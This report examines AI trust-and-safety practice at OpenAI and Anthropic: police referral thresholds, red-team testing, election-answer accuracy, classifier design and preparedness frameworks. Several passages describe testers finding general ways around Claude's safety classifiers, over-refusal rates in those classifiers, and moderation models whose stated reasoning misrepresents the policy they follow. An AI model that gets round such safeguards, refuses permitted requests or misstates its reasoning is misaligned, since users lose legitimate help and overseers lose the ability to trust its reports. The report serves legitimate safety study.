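One argument for reporting more users is that failing to report an attacker can do much more harm than reporting someone harmless. Eight people died in Tumbler Ridge, and about 25 others were wounded. In the hypothetical example, moving from the high to the middle threshold adds 56 unnecessary police inquiries. Many people would accept that number to give officers a chance to prevent one such attack, but fewer would accept 1,000, particularly if an inquiry meant arrest instead of a phone call.

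The imminence requirement suits an emergency, such as a man who writes that he is driving to his former office with a gun. It can miss a teenager who returns to the subject of shootings over several days but may be months from acting, which is when the police have the most time to find out more. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after OpenAI banned her. That shows how someone can fall short of an imminence test and still be dangerous, though it doesn't prove she had a plan in June.

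The gaming platform Roblox also had evidence. Van Rootselaar had allegedly used it to simulate a mass shooting in a shopping mall. Each company saw only part of her behaviour. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA, except that here the barriers were between organisations. The police could have put the parts together if at least one company had contacted them.

Banning the most dangerous users without referring them to the police may be the worst response, because nobody else starts watching the person when the company stops watching the account. A company can also do something between a ban alone and a police referral. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI began notifying parents with linked accounts when it closed a teenager's account for violating its policies on violence. A worried parent can do a great deal short of calling the police, though the victims at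 Tumbler Ridge included the shooter's mother.

Nobody can say whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The police might have found too little to act on, or Van Rootselaar might have told them she was writing fiction, but a referral would have let the police decide whether to act.

Eby wants a national threshold for when AI companies must report a user. That would make companies consistent, but it wouldn't settle how high the threshold should be. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case shows the danger of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. Geist would first make companies disclose their rules and publish yearly totals, then have the government develop uniform requirements if the rules proved too strict.

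### The revised rule

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives on 24 February 2026 and came away disappointed. Two days later, O'Leary wrote that the company had already relaxed its criteria for referring accounts to police. OpenAI still looked for an imminent and credible risk, but it could now refer a user who had not discussed all three of the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that, under the revised criteria, the company would refer the account it had banned in June if it discovered it today.

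The new criteria cover more cases than the legal duty OpenAI denies having, since a therapist's duty applies when a patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI can deny that duty and still adopt the broader criteria, because a company may report more than the law requires. But it can also change the criteria again without asking anyone.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had changed the criteria over "the past several months", so some of the changes may have come before the shooting. Global News asked for the date but did not get one. A revised rule normally applies only to new cases, but if the rule that would have sent Van Rootselaar's name to the police was already in force before 10 February, OpenAI could have made the referral by rechecking accounts it had recently banned for violence. However, O'Leary also attributed the changes to the company's "continued learnings", so the rule might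 not have covered her until after the attack.

In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year. He said afterwards that the company would review old cases under the new standards and report to the RCMP where necessary. An OpenAI spokesperson described other improvements but did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

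O'Leary also promised direct points of contact with the Canadian police so that referrals would quickly reach the right officers. The change is modest but useful. X's safety teams, by comparison, had struggled even to find out which team at xAI to call.

Altman apologised in a letter that a local newspaper published in late April, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement to the ...". Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

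A few days later, OpenAI explained its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Software flags an account, and trained reviewers assess it in context, including patterns over time. More serious cases go to a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk. The post does not name the person who makes the final decision or explain what happens when an investigator disagrees with that decision. It also does not mention Tumbler Ridge, as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* points out.

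### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so this is roughly one user in a million, or fewer. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether the revised rule led to more referrals. OpenAI also didn't say which countries received the referrals or how many led to an arrest. The total can't show whether the threshold is in the right place, because a company could reach it by reporting 200 people planning real attacks or 200 people writing fiction.

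OpenAI already publishes more detailed counts for some other disclosures. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for the first half of 2026 and separates three kinds of government request for user data.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the October announcement also said that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which someone fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account if this happens repeatedly. These measures can apply well before anyone considers a referral, so a mistake should harm the user much less than a police visit would.

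OpenAI promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will contain anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to particular figures. Useful figures would include how many users the company refers to the police, how often the police find a real danger, and how many banned users it catches coming back. The most useful figure for the dispute over June 2025 would be how often investigators recommend a referral and their superiors reject it.

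## Anthropic: policy, testing and enforcement in one team

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gives one team most of the jobs that OpenAI divides among several. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), its Safeguards team combines policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. Its members write the usage policy, test new models against it, build classifiers to detect breaches and investigate the most serious misuse. A tester who finds a fault is therefore on the same team as the people who can change the policy and the classifiers. Nearly all the public evidence about how this works comes from Anthropic, and most of the examples it gives are successes.

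One important handoff remains, from Safeguards to the teams that train Claude. When Safeguards finds harmful answers, it can work with those teams to change the reward models used in training. It can also change the system prompt, which is quicker. But the system prompt that Anthropic writes for Claude.ai, its consumer site, doesn't necessarily apply to products that other companies build on Claude.

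In Anthropic's job listing for a *Safeguards Policy Analyst, Fraud & Scams*, one person drafts the fraud policy, designs the automated enforcement and human review, writes the guidelines behind the classifiers, and reads flagged content to decide cases and find gaps in the policy. The analyst would still need engineers to build the software but could tell them directly what the rule should catch, whereas the engineers in the invented eating-disorder case never saw the tester's note.

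### How policy vulnerability testing works

Since 2023, Anthropic has checked its rules with a kind of red teaming that it calls policy vulnerability testing, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024*. It has three steps:

1. Outside experts help Safeguards identify a concern. They have included specialists in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health.
2. Testers put difficult prompts to Claude and compare its answers with the policy. In election tests, they looked for inaccurate information, unequal treatment of candidates and how often Claude refused harmful requests, as Anthropic wrote in a review of its 2024 election work.
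3. Safeguards uses the results to change the policy, the model's training or the detection systems.

The right fix depends on what went wrong. Suppose Claude helps someone write a leaflet that gives voters the wrong election date. The policy already forbids this, so the trainers need to teach Claude to refuse, and the engineers need a classifier that finds other people who try it. Now suppose Claude gives an honest voter last year's registration deadline. A classifier that looks for misuse won't detect this error, because the voter has broken no rule.

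Anthropic's description leaves out who decides when the experts and its staff disagree, and whether the experts retest the repair.

### Spam and the computer-use tool

Anthropic gives the example of a tool that lets Claude operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Before launch, testers found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Someone using an ordinary chatbot to write a thousand fake reviews still has to get them posted, but a model that can use a web browser could post them too.

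Anthropic developed new ways to detect this misuse before it released the tool. It also gave itself the option to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. Anthropic could reasonably do this on weaker evidence than it would need for a ban, because a wrongly suspected customer would lose only one feature and keep the rest of Claude.

Spam can be hard to recognise from a single post. Anthropic's software monitors computer use by summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries for signs of trouble across an account. The invented company's classifier read one message at a time, so it would have missed such a pattern.

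The finding came early enough to act on and reached people who could build a remedy. It was also fairly easy to accept, because the remedy let the launch go ahead. The finding changed the product, but it is unclear how well the change worked, because Anthropic does not say how many accounts have lost the tool or how much spam still gets through. It also does not say whether the work delayed the release.

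### The voting banner of 2024

Anthropic's other example began with a test of what Claude told voters. Claude is trained on text collected up to a certain date, so without a web search it can give a deadline that a state has since changed. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, to find out when Claude might give outdated information. Anthropic then added a banner to Claude.ai that directed people with questions about voting to sources such as TurboVote, a service run by the nonprofit Democracy Works.

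Events were more complicated than Anthropic's summary suggests. In January 2024, the news organisation Proof News and an academic laboratory tested Claude and four other models on questions about elections. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that experts judged about half of the five models' answers inaccurate. In February, Anthropic announced that it would direct voters to TurboVote, and Democracy Works (2024) confirmed the partnership on the 20th. Anthropic hasn't said when ISD ran its tests, so they may have prompted the plan, or Anthropic may already have chosen that remedy.

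The fix was also late. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes a second test, run about a month after the first results came out. The journalists asked Claude's consumer chatbot six questions that they had already sent to Anthropic as examples of failures. Claude never mentioned TurboVote. An Anthropic spokesperson blamed "a couple of bugs".

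Alex Sanderford of Anthropic had told Proof News that the election safeguards would reach the chatbot first. The company hoped to improve the controls in its developer interface (API) later. Other companies use the API to build Claude into their products, so Anthropic knew in early 2024 that its fix covered only one of the ways people used Claude.

### From 2024 to the 2026 midterms

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* announced that the banner would return on Claude.ai for the US midterm elections, and that Brazilian voters would get a similar one. But Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to handle the 2026 US midterms* points out that the banner appears in addition to Claude's usual answer. It doesn't help a voter who ignores it and trusts a wrong deadline in the answer.

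Anthropic and two outside organisations tested Claude on election questions that year, but they measured different things.

| Who tested, and when | What the test measured | Result for Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reported in April | Whether Claude declined harmful election requests and helped with legitimate ones | Appropriate responses to 100% (Opus 4.7) and 99.8% (Sonnet 4.6) |
| Anthropic, reported in April | Whether questions about the midterms triggered a web search | 92% (Opus 4.7) and 95% (Sonnet 4.6) |
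| ISD, in June | Whether answers to voters' questions were accurate and complete | 64% in English and about 50% in Spanish (Sonnet 4.6) |
| Innovating for the Public Good, in October | Whether answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated | About one in three was |

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports the ISD results. ISD had helped Anthropic find outdated answers in 2024 and was still finding them two years later. Claude was one of five models that gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters whose signature on a mail-in ballot doesn't match the one on file. These voters had five calendar days after the election to fix the problem, rather than the five business days allowed under the old rule, so anyone who relied on the old rule could have been two days late.

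ISD's test was hard. ISD chose ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, ran each question only once and counted incomplete answers as failures. It also reached Claude through the developer interface, but with web search turned on. In Anthropic's own test, Sonnet 4.6 had nearly always searched when asked about the midterms, so searching evidently did not ensure a correct answer.

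Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned a larger test of seven AI services, with questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers on voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

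The day before the election, NPR published a story on these results, McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had done part of their work through the developer interface. The nonprofit responded that it had checked internally and found Claude's answers there comparable to those on the web. Neither statement settles the dispute, since the check was internal and Anthropic said only that safeguards "may" have been inactive.

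Neither explanation is reassuring. If missing safeguards explain the errors, Anthropic had acknowledged the gap in early 2024 and left it open for more than two and a half years. If the nonprofit is right, people on the website got wrong answers about as often, though perhaps with a banner beside them. The banner does reduce the danger by giving doubtful voters somewhere to check. Anthropic also can't easily put one in other companies' products, since those companies design their own screens.

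Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 Anthropic announced a plan to give Claude state-specific voting information from Democracy Works. This could improve the answers themselves. The nonprofit's October sample may include answers from before the change. Even if the data worked perfectly, it came less than three weeks before the election, when registration had already closed in some states. De la Fuente and colleagues criticise AI companies for timing such partnerships to general elections, which leaves voters in primaries and local elections with less reliable answers.

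The public record suggests that Anthropic kept the banner from one election to the next but did not carry over a reliable fix for the problem it was meant to address. One reason may be that the usage policy mainly covers what users do, such as spreading misleading information about voting. Claude did very well when Anthropic tested it against that policy in April, but a model can pass such a test and still give an honest voter the wrong date. OpenAI had a similar gap before its sycophancy problem in 2025, when the tests that could block a launch mostly covered deliberate misuse. A team can combine policy, testing and enforcement and still have nobody responsible for the accuracy of ordinary answers. Anthropic has not said publicly who had that job between the two elections.

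Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) stated that the company's safeguards had pointed people to reliable sources and that misuse had remained rare. Both statements could be true even if a third of the answers on voting logistics were wrong. The errors also mattered more as the election approached, because the share of US conversations on Claude.ai about elections or voting rose from about 0.5% in a one-week September sample (Anthropic, *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, 2026) to more than 5% on Election Day.

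### What government testers changed

Anthropic has given two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, much deeper access than the nonprofit had. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the two bodies tested classifiers that stop people from tricking Claude into giving dangerous help. They found weaknesses before and after Anthropic released the models, and its engineers used the findings to strengthen the classifiers.

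In one case, government testers found a general way around the safeguards. Anthropic decided that blocking that one attack was not enough, so it restructured the safeguard to address the underlying weakness. The invented company's engineer, by contrast, checked only that the tester's original prompts no longer worked.

The government testers received versions of Claude with and without safeguards, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then try it against stronger defences. They also saw the classifiers' scores, descriptions of the safeguards and the detailed content rules. At critical times, they were in touch with Anthropic's staff every day. This access and contact avoid many of the problems of an ordinary handoff, in which a tester sends a report and may never learn what the engineers thought of it.

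Such close contact could make the testers less independent over time, but the people who assess their work are employed by government, not Anthropic, which should help. The arrangement is voluntary, and this account of it comes from Anthropic. The two bodies contribute expertise in national security, so their work provides little evidence of whether Claude gets a registration deadline right.

### The missing independent check

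A combined team should be faster and lose less information, and the computer-use example is consistent with that. But its members may end up checking their own work.

Suppose a fraud analyst defines a romance scam as an attempt to get money from someone by pretending to love them, and scammers have 1,000 conversations with the chatbot in a month. In 600, they ask for help with a message that requests money. In the other 400, they ask only for affectionate messages to win the victim's trust, which the definition doesn't cover. The classifier flags 540 of the 600, along with 60 innocent conversations.

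| Measure | By the analyst's definition | Counting every scam conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged conversations that are scams (precision) | 540 of 600, or 90% | 540 of 600, or 90% |
| Share of scam conversations that the classifier flags (recall) | 540 of 600, or 90% | 540 of 1,000, or 54% |

The analyst would see 90% on both measures and might reasonably conclude that the classifier works well. Reading more flagged conversations would not reveal the problem, because the classifier never flags the 400 missing ones. Someone who had not written the definition would be more likely to question it, particularly if they looked at a random sample of unflagged conversations or talked to victims.

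Anthropic has some protection against this. Its threat intelligence team looks for misuse that existing detection systems miss and tries to evade the company's safeguards, according to *Jacob Klein*, RSA Conference's biography of the team's head. These investigators know how real scammers behave, which should make their test attacks realistic. But they belong to Safeguards too, so they are not a fully independent check on it.

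Staff can also raise concerns outside their chain of command. Anthropic (2025) lists an emergency alert system, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its commitments on catastrophic risks. An employee who thought Claude's voting answers were unacceptable could post in the forum, but the anonymous channel, as Anthropic describes it, would not cover that complaint.

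In both 2024 and 2026, outsiders provided the public evidence that Claude's voting answers were unreliable. Anthropic may have found the same errors privately, but the results it published in April did not cover the accuracy of those answers. It could check them regularly and quite cheaply by having ISD or another outside group repeat the same kinds of questions before every major election, with the correct answers updated. The group would need to test both the website and the developer interface, and publish the error rates. Because the results would reflect on Safeguards, someone outside that team should probably decide whether to commission the test.

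## Using the written policy itself as the classifier's instructions

Even when one team writes a policy and builds the classifier that enforces it, the classifier usually learns the policy indirectly. Engineers have traditionally trained classifiers on thousands of examples that people labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is never given the policy and has to infer it from what the examples have in common. A language model can use the policy more directly, either by reading it whenever it judges something or by writing the training examples from it.

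### How a rule changes on its way to a classifier

In the older approach, staff turn the policy into enforcement guidance, labellers apply the guidance to examples, and engineers train the classifier on the labels. The rule's meaning can shift at each step. In the invented company, the policy manager banned helping anyone conceal an eating disorder, and the guidance reduced that ban to four single-message examples. Suppose labellers then see a conversation with an adult in recovery who would rather not discuss meals with colleagues. The four examples don't cover her case, so one labeller marks the conversation as a violation and another doesn't. If most of the marked violations mention mothers and dinners, the classifier may learn to detect those words instead of concealment.

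Changing the rule is slow. Suppose the manager adds an exception for people in recovery, which might affect 20,000 labelled examples. If two people each spend a minute on every example, the work takes about 670 hours, or just over two weeks for ten people each labelling for 30 hours a week. The company also needs perhaps a week beforehand to rewrite the guidance and train the labellers, and a week afterwards to retrain and test the classifier, so the exception takes more than four weeks to reach users.

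Relabelling old data is often impractical, according to *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), by Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify. But if engineers mix old labels with new ones, the classifier learns a blend of two rules. Many labels can become outdated at once. *Case as Judge* (2026), by Lu, Li and colleagues, describes a collection of 50,000 posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, 10,000 of which needed a different label after a policy change. The researchers built the collection to test how systems cope with such changes, so an ordinary revision may affect fewer posts.

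The older route has the advantage that one person's misreading has little effect on a classifier trained on thousands of labels. When a model works directly from the policy, an ambiguous sentence can affect every decision.

### A model that reads the policy

In 2023, OpenAI was experimenting with GPT-4 as a moderator, and it reported in *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* that this cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours. In October 2025, the company released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. The user supplies a written policy, which staff can edit to change the rules, and something to judge, such as a message or a whole conversation. The model returns a verdict and its reasoning, and the user's own software determines what action to take.

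This approach still depends on human judgement. OpenAI based these models on its internal tool Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding it for matching experts' decisions about how policies apply. The tool learned from those decisions how to apply written policies in general, so a company doesn't need newly labelled examples for each new rule.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares these two models with the general-purpose models they are based on and with GPT-5. The last two columns show F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

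| Model | Right on every policy at once | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The first column understates how often the models were right about a single policy, because OpenAI gave each model several policies together and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right about all of them. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, but with five, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only about 47% of the time, assuming its mistakes were independent. The extra training clearly helped on this test, but on the two public tests the differences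 are small, and GPT-5 did better than gpt-oss-safeguard on one of them.

The table doesn't include a traditional classifier. OpenAI acknowledges that a traditional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks.

The other limit is that reading a policy and reasoning about it takes far more computing than running a small classifier. In some launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of its total computing to safety reasoning. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content and sends only that to Safety Reasoner. This brings back part of the older chain. If the invented company did the same, its fast classifier might detect only a question about family dinners and not send the conversation to the model that had the full rule.

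The model's stated reasoning can help a policy writer find an unclear sentence in the policy, but it isn't reliable. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't match the policy the model was given.

### Rules that generate the examples

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers take the second route. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system that stops people from getting Claude to help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. It works as follows:

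1. Staff write a "constitution", which lists permitted and prohibited kinds of content. In the one for chemical weapons, explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is prohibited.
2. A model without safety training writes requests and answers of each kind.
3. Software translates and rewords them, and an automated red team adds attempts to get around the rules.
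4. Engineers add harmless material from contractors, then train one classifier to check users' messages and another to check Claude's answers as it produces them.
5. They set how suspicious the classifiers must be before they block something.

The finished classifier still doesn't receive the constitution as input. But when a rule changes, engineers can use a model to generate new examples and retrain the classifier without waiting for human labellers. Generating the examples is probably the weak point, because a model that misinterprets a rule can repeat the mistake in thousands of them.

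The prototype resisted attacks well but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable. An improved classifier covering the same subject matter had a wrongful refusal rate of about 1.74%. A version limited to chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to Claude's refusals and 23.7% to the cost of running it. Anthropic achieved these results by adjusting the thresholds, varying the training examples more and greatly expanding the list of permitted content. A policy that lists only prohibitions would have given the classifier little help in recognizing harmless requests, such as a chemistry student's homework questions.

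*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a successor that refused 0.05% of requests in production traffic. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals should be lower. Refusals fell by about a third from the previous generation's rate of 0.073%. That figure, from the paper's own table, is a fairer baseline than the earlier 0.38% the paper uses. The computing required fell much more, to 3.5% of what the previous generation used. If that generation added about a quarter to the computing needed to run Claude, as the 2025 version did, the new one adds less than 1%.

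Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A detector that needs very little compute checks every conversation using signals from inside Claude as it writes. It passes about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier, which judges the answer together with what the user asked.

Sharma and colleagues also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to act as a classifier with and without examples, with classifiers they had trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks, refused less ordinary traffic and cost less to run. This agrees with OpenAI's admission about trained classifiers, although reasoning models have improved a great deal since. Weapons are also unusually well suited to training, because the rules change slowly and a failure could be catastrophic. A gaming forum that revises its rule on cheating every month would probably do better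 with a model given the current rule as instructions.

### One sentence, read literally

Suppose the invented company gives such a model the policy manager's sentence: "Do not help anyone hide an eating disorder." A trained reviewer knows what the manager was worried about and fills in the rest. A model may take the words at face value, which can make it too strict in one conversation and too lenient in the next. The manager rewrites the rule:

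- Judge the chatbot's latest answer in the light of the whole conversation.
- Block it if it gives a real person ways to hide disordered eating from a parent, partner, carer or doctor, even if nobody has named an illness.
- Allow it if it explains warning signs to someone who is worried about another person.
- Allow it if it helps an adult in recovery to keep their medical history private, unless it also helps them to skip meals.
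- If none of these fits, or two of them conflict, send the conversation to a reviewer.

| Conversation (invented) | Reviewer, first version | Model reading the first version literally | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl of fifteen who has described starving herself asks how to get out of family dinners | Block | Allow, because her question mentions no illness | Block |
| An adult in recovery asks how to avoid talking about food at work | Allow | Block, because colleagues won't find out | Allow |
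| A parent asks how teenagers hide the illness | Allow | Block, because the answer describes hiding it | Allow |
| An adult in recovery wants an excuse to miss a work lunch | Depends on the reviewer | Block | Send to a reviewer |

A current model might avoid some of these mistakes with the first version, but the manager can't assume it will. The rewritten version also has gaps. For example, it doesn't mention teachers, so if a pupil wants to deceive one, the conversation goes to a reviewer, who may well wonder why. The manager can fix that in a minute, but only once someone points it out.

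### How wording and layout change decisions

Changes to a policy that look trivial to a person can affect how well a model applies it. Palla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort requests for playlists under several versions of the same policy, using 2,115 texts that moderators had helped to label. A version with headings and bullet points scored highest and a wordy one lowest. Adding facts and examples improved accuracy on average, so the problem with the wordy version was probably padding.

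Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing, both averaged about 79% accuracy but made different decisions about the same requests. If each version is wrong about 210 of every 1,000 requests, the two could disagree on as many as 420. A manager who compared only the averages would not see that the edit had changed any decisions.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) tested an even smaller change, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On a set of ethics questions, the share of violations that the small model Gemma-2-9B missed rose from 6% to 46%, while its false alarms fell from 26% to 4%. Gemma-2-9B dates from 2024, and newer models seem steadier. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Between 95% and 96% of decisions stayed the same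 whether a model received short or detailed instructions. Even so, a change in one decision in twenty matters when fewer than 3% of ordinary posts break the rules. Detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts flagged, which brought the models' decisions closer to human judgement.

On a random sample of 1,000 posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. That result rests on only about 27 harmful posts, and nearly half of the posts Gemini flagged were harmless. The models also applied the policy selectively. When the researchers asked two of them to cite the rules behind their decisions, about 40% of the 177 rules were never cited by either model, though some of those rules may cover rare situations. When the two models disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. For example, one would cite the definition of rudeness and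 the other an exception to it. Two of the researchers then judged which model was right and often disagreed with each other, so part of the problem is the policy itself.

Worse, a model may ignore the policy text. *LPG* (2026) tested for this by deleting the only rule that a piece of content broke, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% if it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised safety model, did so in only 36%. A later audit, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), gave *LPG*'s own model a harder test by replacing the broken rule with one that permitted the same behaviour. The model changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases. Yet it could usually identify which rule applied, so a policy writer who checked its citations would have thought it was following the policy.

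Explanations can mislead in the same way. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested how eight systems handled slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. Adding definitions affected only the systems that had the policy in their prompt, and it changed their explanations more than their decisions.

Lu and colleagues do not prompt a model for the final decision, partly because a model can judge the same post differently from one run to the next. Their system compares each new post with 40,000 decided cases and decides by a vote among the closest ones. If no case is close enough, the post goes to a person. To change the policy, staff relabel the cases. This is quicker than retraining a classifier, but it brings back some of the labelling that prompting with the written policy avoids. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues found little benefit in giving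 models past decisions instead of rules. Gemini 3.5 was about as accurate either way, but including past decisions nearly tripled the cost.

### The work that moves to policy writers

Both shorter routes remove the step in which labellers turn guidance into thousands of separate judgements. This is faster, and probably more accurate where a company used to train on outdated labels. But Palla and colleagues describe how labellers also tried out draft policies on hypothetical cases and told the writers what was unclear. A model will usually return a verdict even when the rule is unclear, so writers need other ways to find their mistakes.

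The first is a test set. In OpenAI's 2023 method, policy experts label a small set of examples, GPT-4 labels the same set without seeing their answers, and the experts examine the disagreements and clarify the policy's wording. After several rounds, the policy may fit those examples better than it fits real conversations, so the writer should reserve some examples for a final check. If one version gets 45 of 50 examples right and another gets 47, chance could easily explain the difference. The set should also include pairs in which the content stays the same but the rule changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) scores image classifiers on such pairs and gives credit only if the model is right under both rules, which would expose a model that ignores the change.

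Writers also need version control, a dated record of every change to the text. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy" that includes the reason for each change, though they admit that recording every comma would be a burden. The record should also name the model, because a new model may apply the same words differently. With such a record, Facebook might have caught its mislaid exception. The record would also show who made each change. Palla and colleagues note that engineers who refine prompts now shape policy, often without training in it. An engineer who shortens a prompt to save computing might delete the exception for people in recovery without realising it was a policy decision.

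Human reviewers and the people who train the chatbot need the same text as the classifier. Otherwise a company's working instructions can contradict its policy, as Meta's did. Most companies will also keep some older classifiers for speed. A simple check is to give the reviewers, the older classifiers and the policy-reading model the same random sample each week and look at where they disagree. The sample has to include content that no system flagged.

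Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that even a well-tested prompt can't guarantee what a model will do. They want users to be able to appeal, and models to assist human decisions rather than replace them. They also warn that moderators who stop applying the rules themselves will lose the knowledge they need to improve those rules. Full human review is unrealistic for a chatbot with millions of conversations a day, but the company can still send appeals and doubtful cases to people who can get the rule changed.

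Red-team findings belong in the test set too. If the invented company's policy manager had added all five of the tester's messages, the company would have tested every later version of the rule, and every new model, on the whole conversation.

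## Company frameworks and laws that name who must decide and who must be told

AI companies have settled in advance who reviews the evidence and who decides what to do about a few extreme dangers, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Governments have also begun to require large developers to publish such procedures and to report some incidents by a deadline. These rules are meant to establish beforehand who makes a decision and who should hear about a danger, which people at Twitter, Meta and OpenAI argued about afterwards. The rules cover only a small part of trust and safety.

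### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of danger. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while it is still developing the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, a test result goes through four stages:

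1. Staff test the model and report on its capabilities and safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of safety leaders from across the company.
2. The group recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards.
3. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

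The people who have studied the danger most closely can therefore only make recommendations, like Twitter's safety policy team in 2020. The framework also doesn't name the group's members (*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, 2025), so outsiders can't tell whether any of them work for an executive who wants the launch. Staff who suspect a breach can report it under the company's policy on raising concerns. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

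GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Critical rating determined what protection the model needed but did not stop OpenAI from releasing it two days later with stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing.

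OpenAI was already revising the framework by then. The *Financial Times* had also reported that in July the company disbanded its preparedness team, which carried out the first stage of the process. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. In the versions in force from October 2024 to February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision after reading a report on the model's capabilities.

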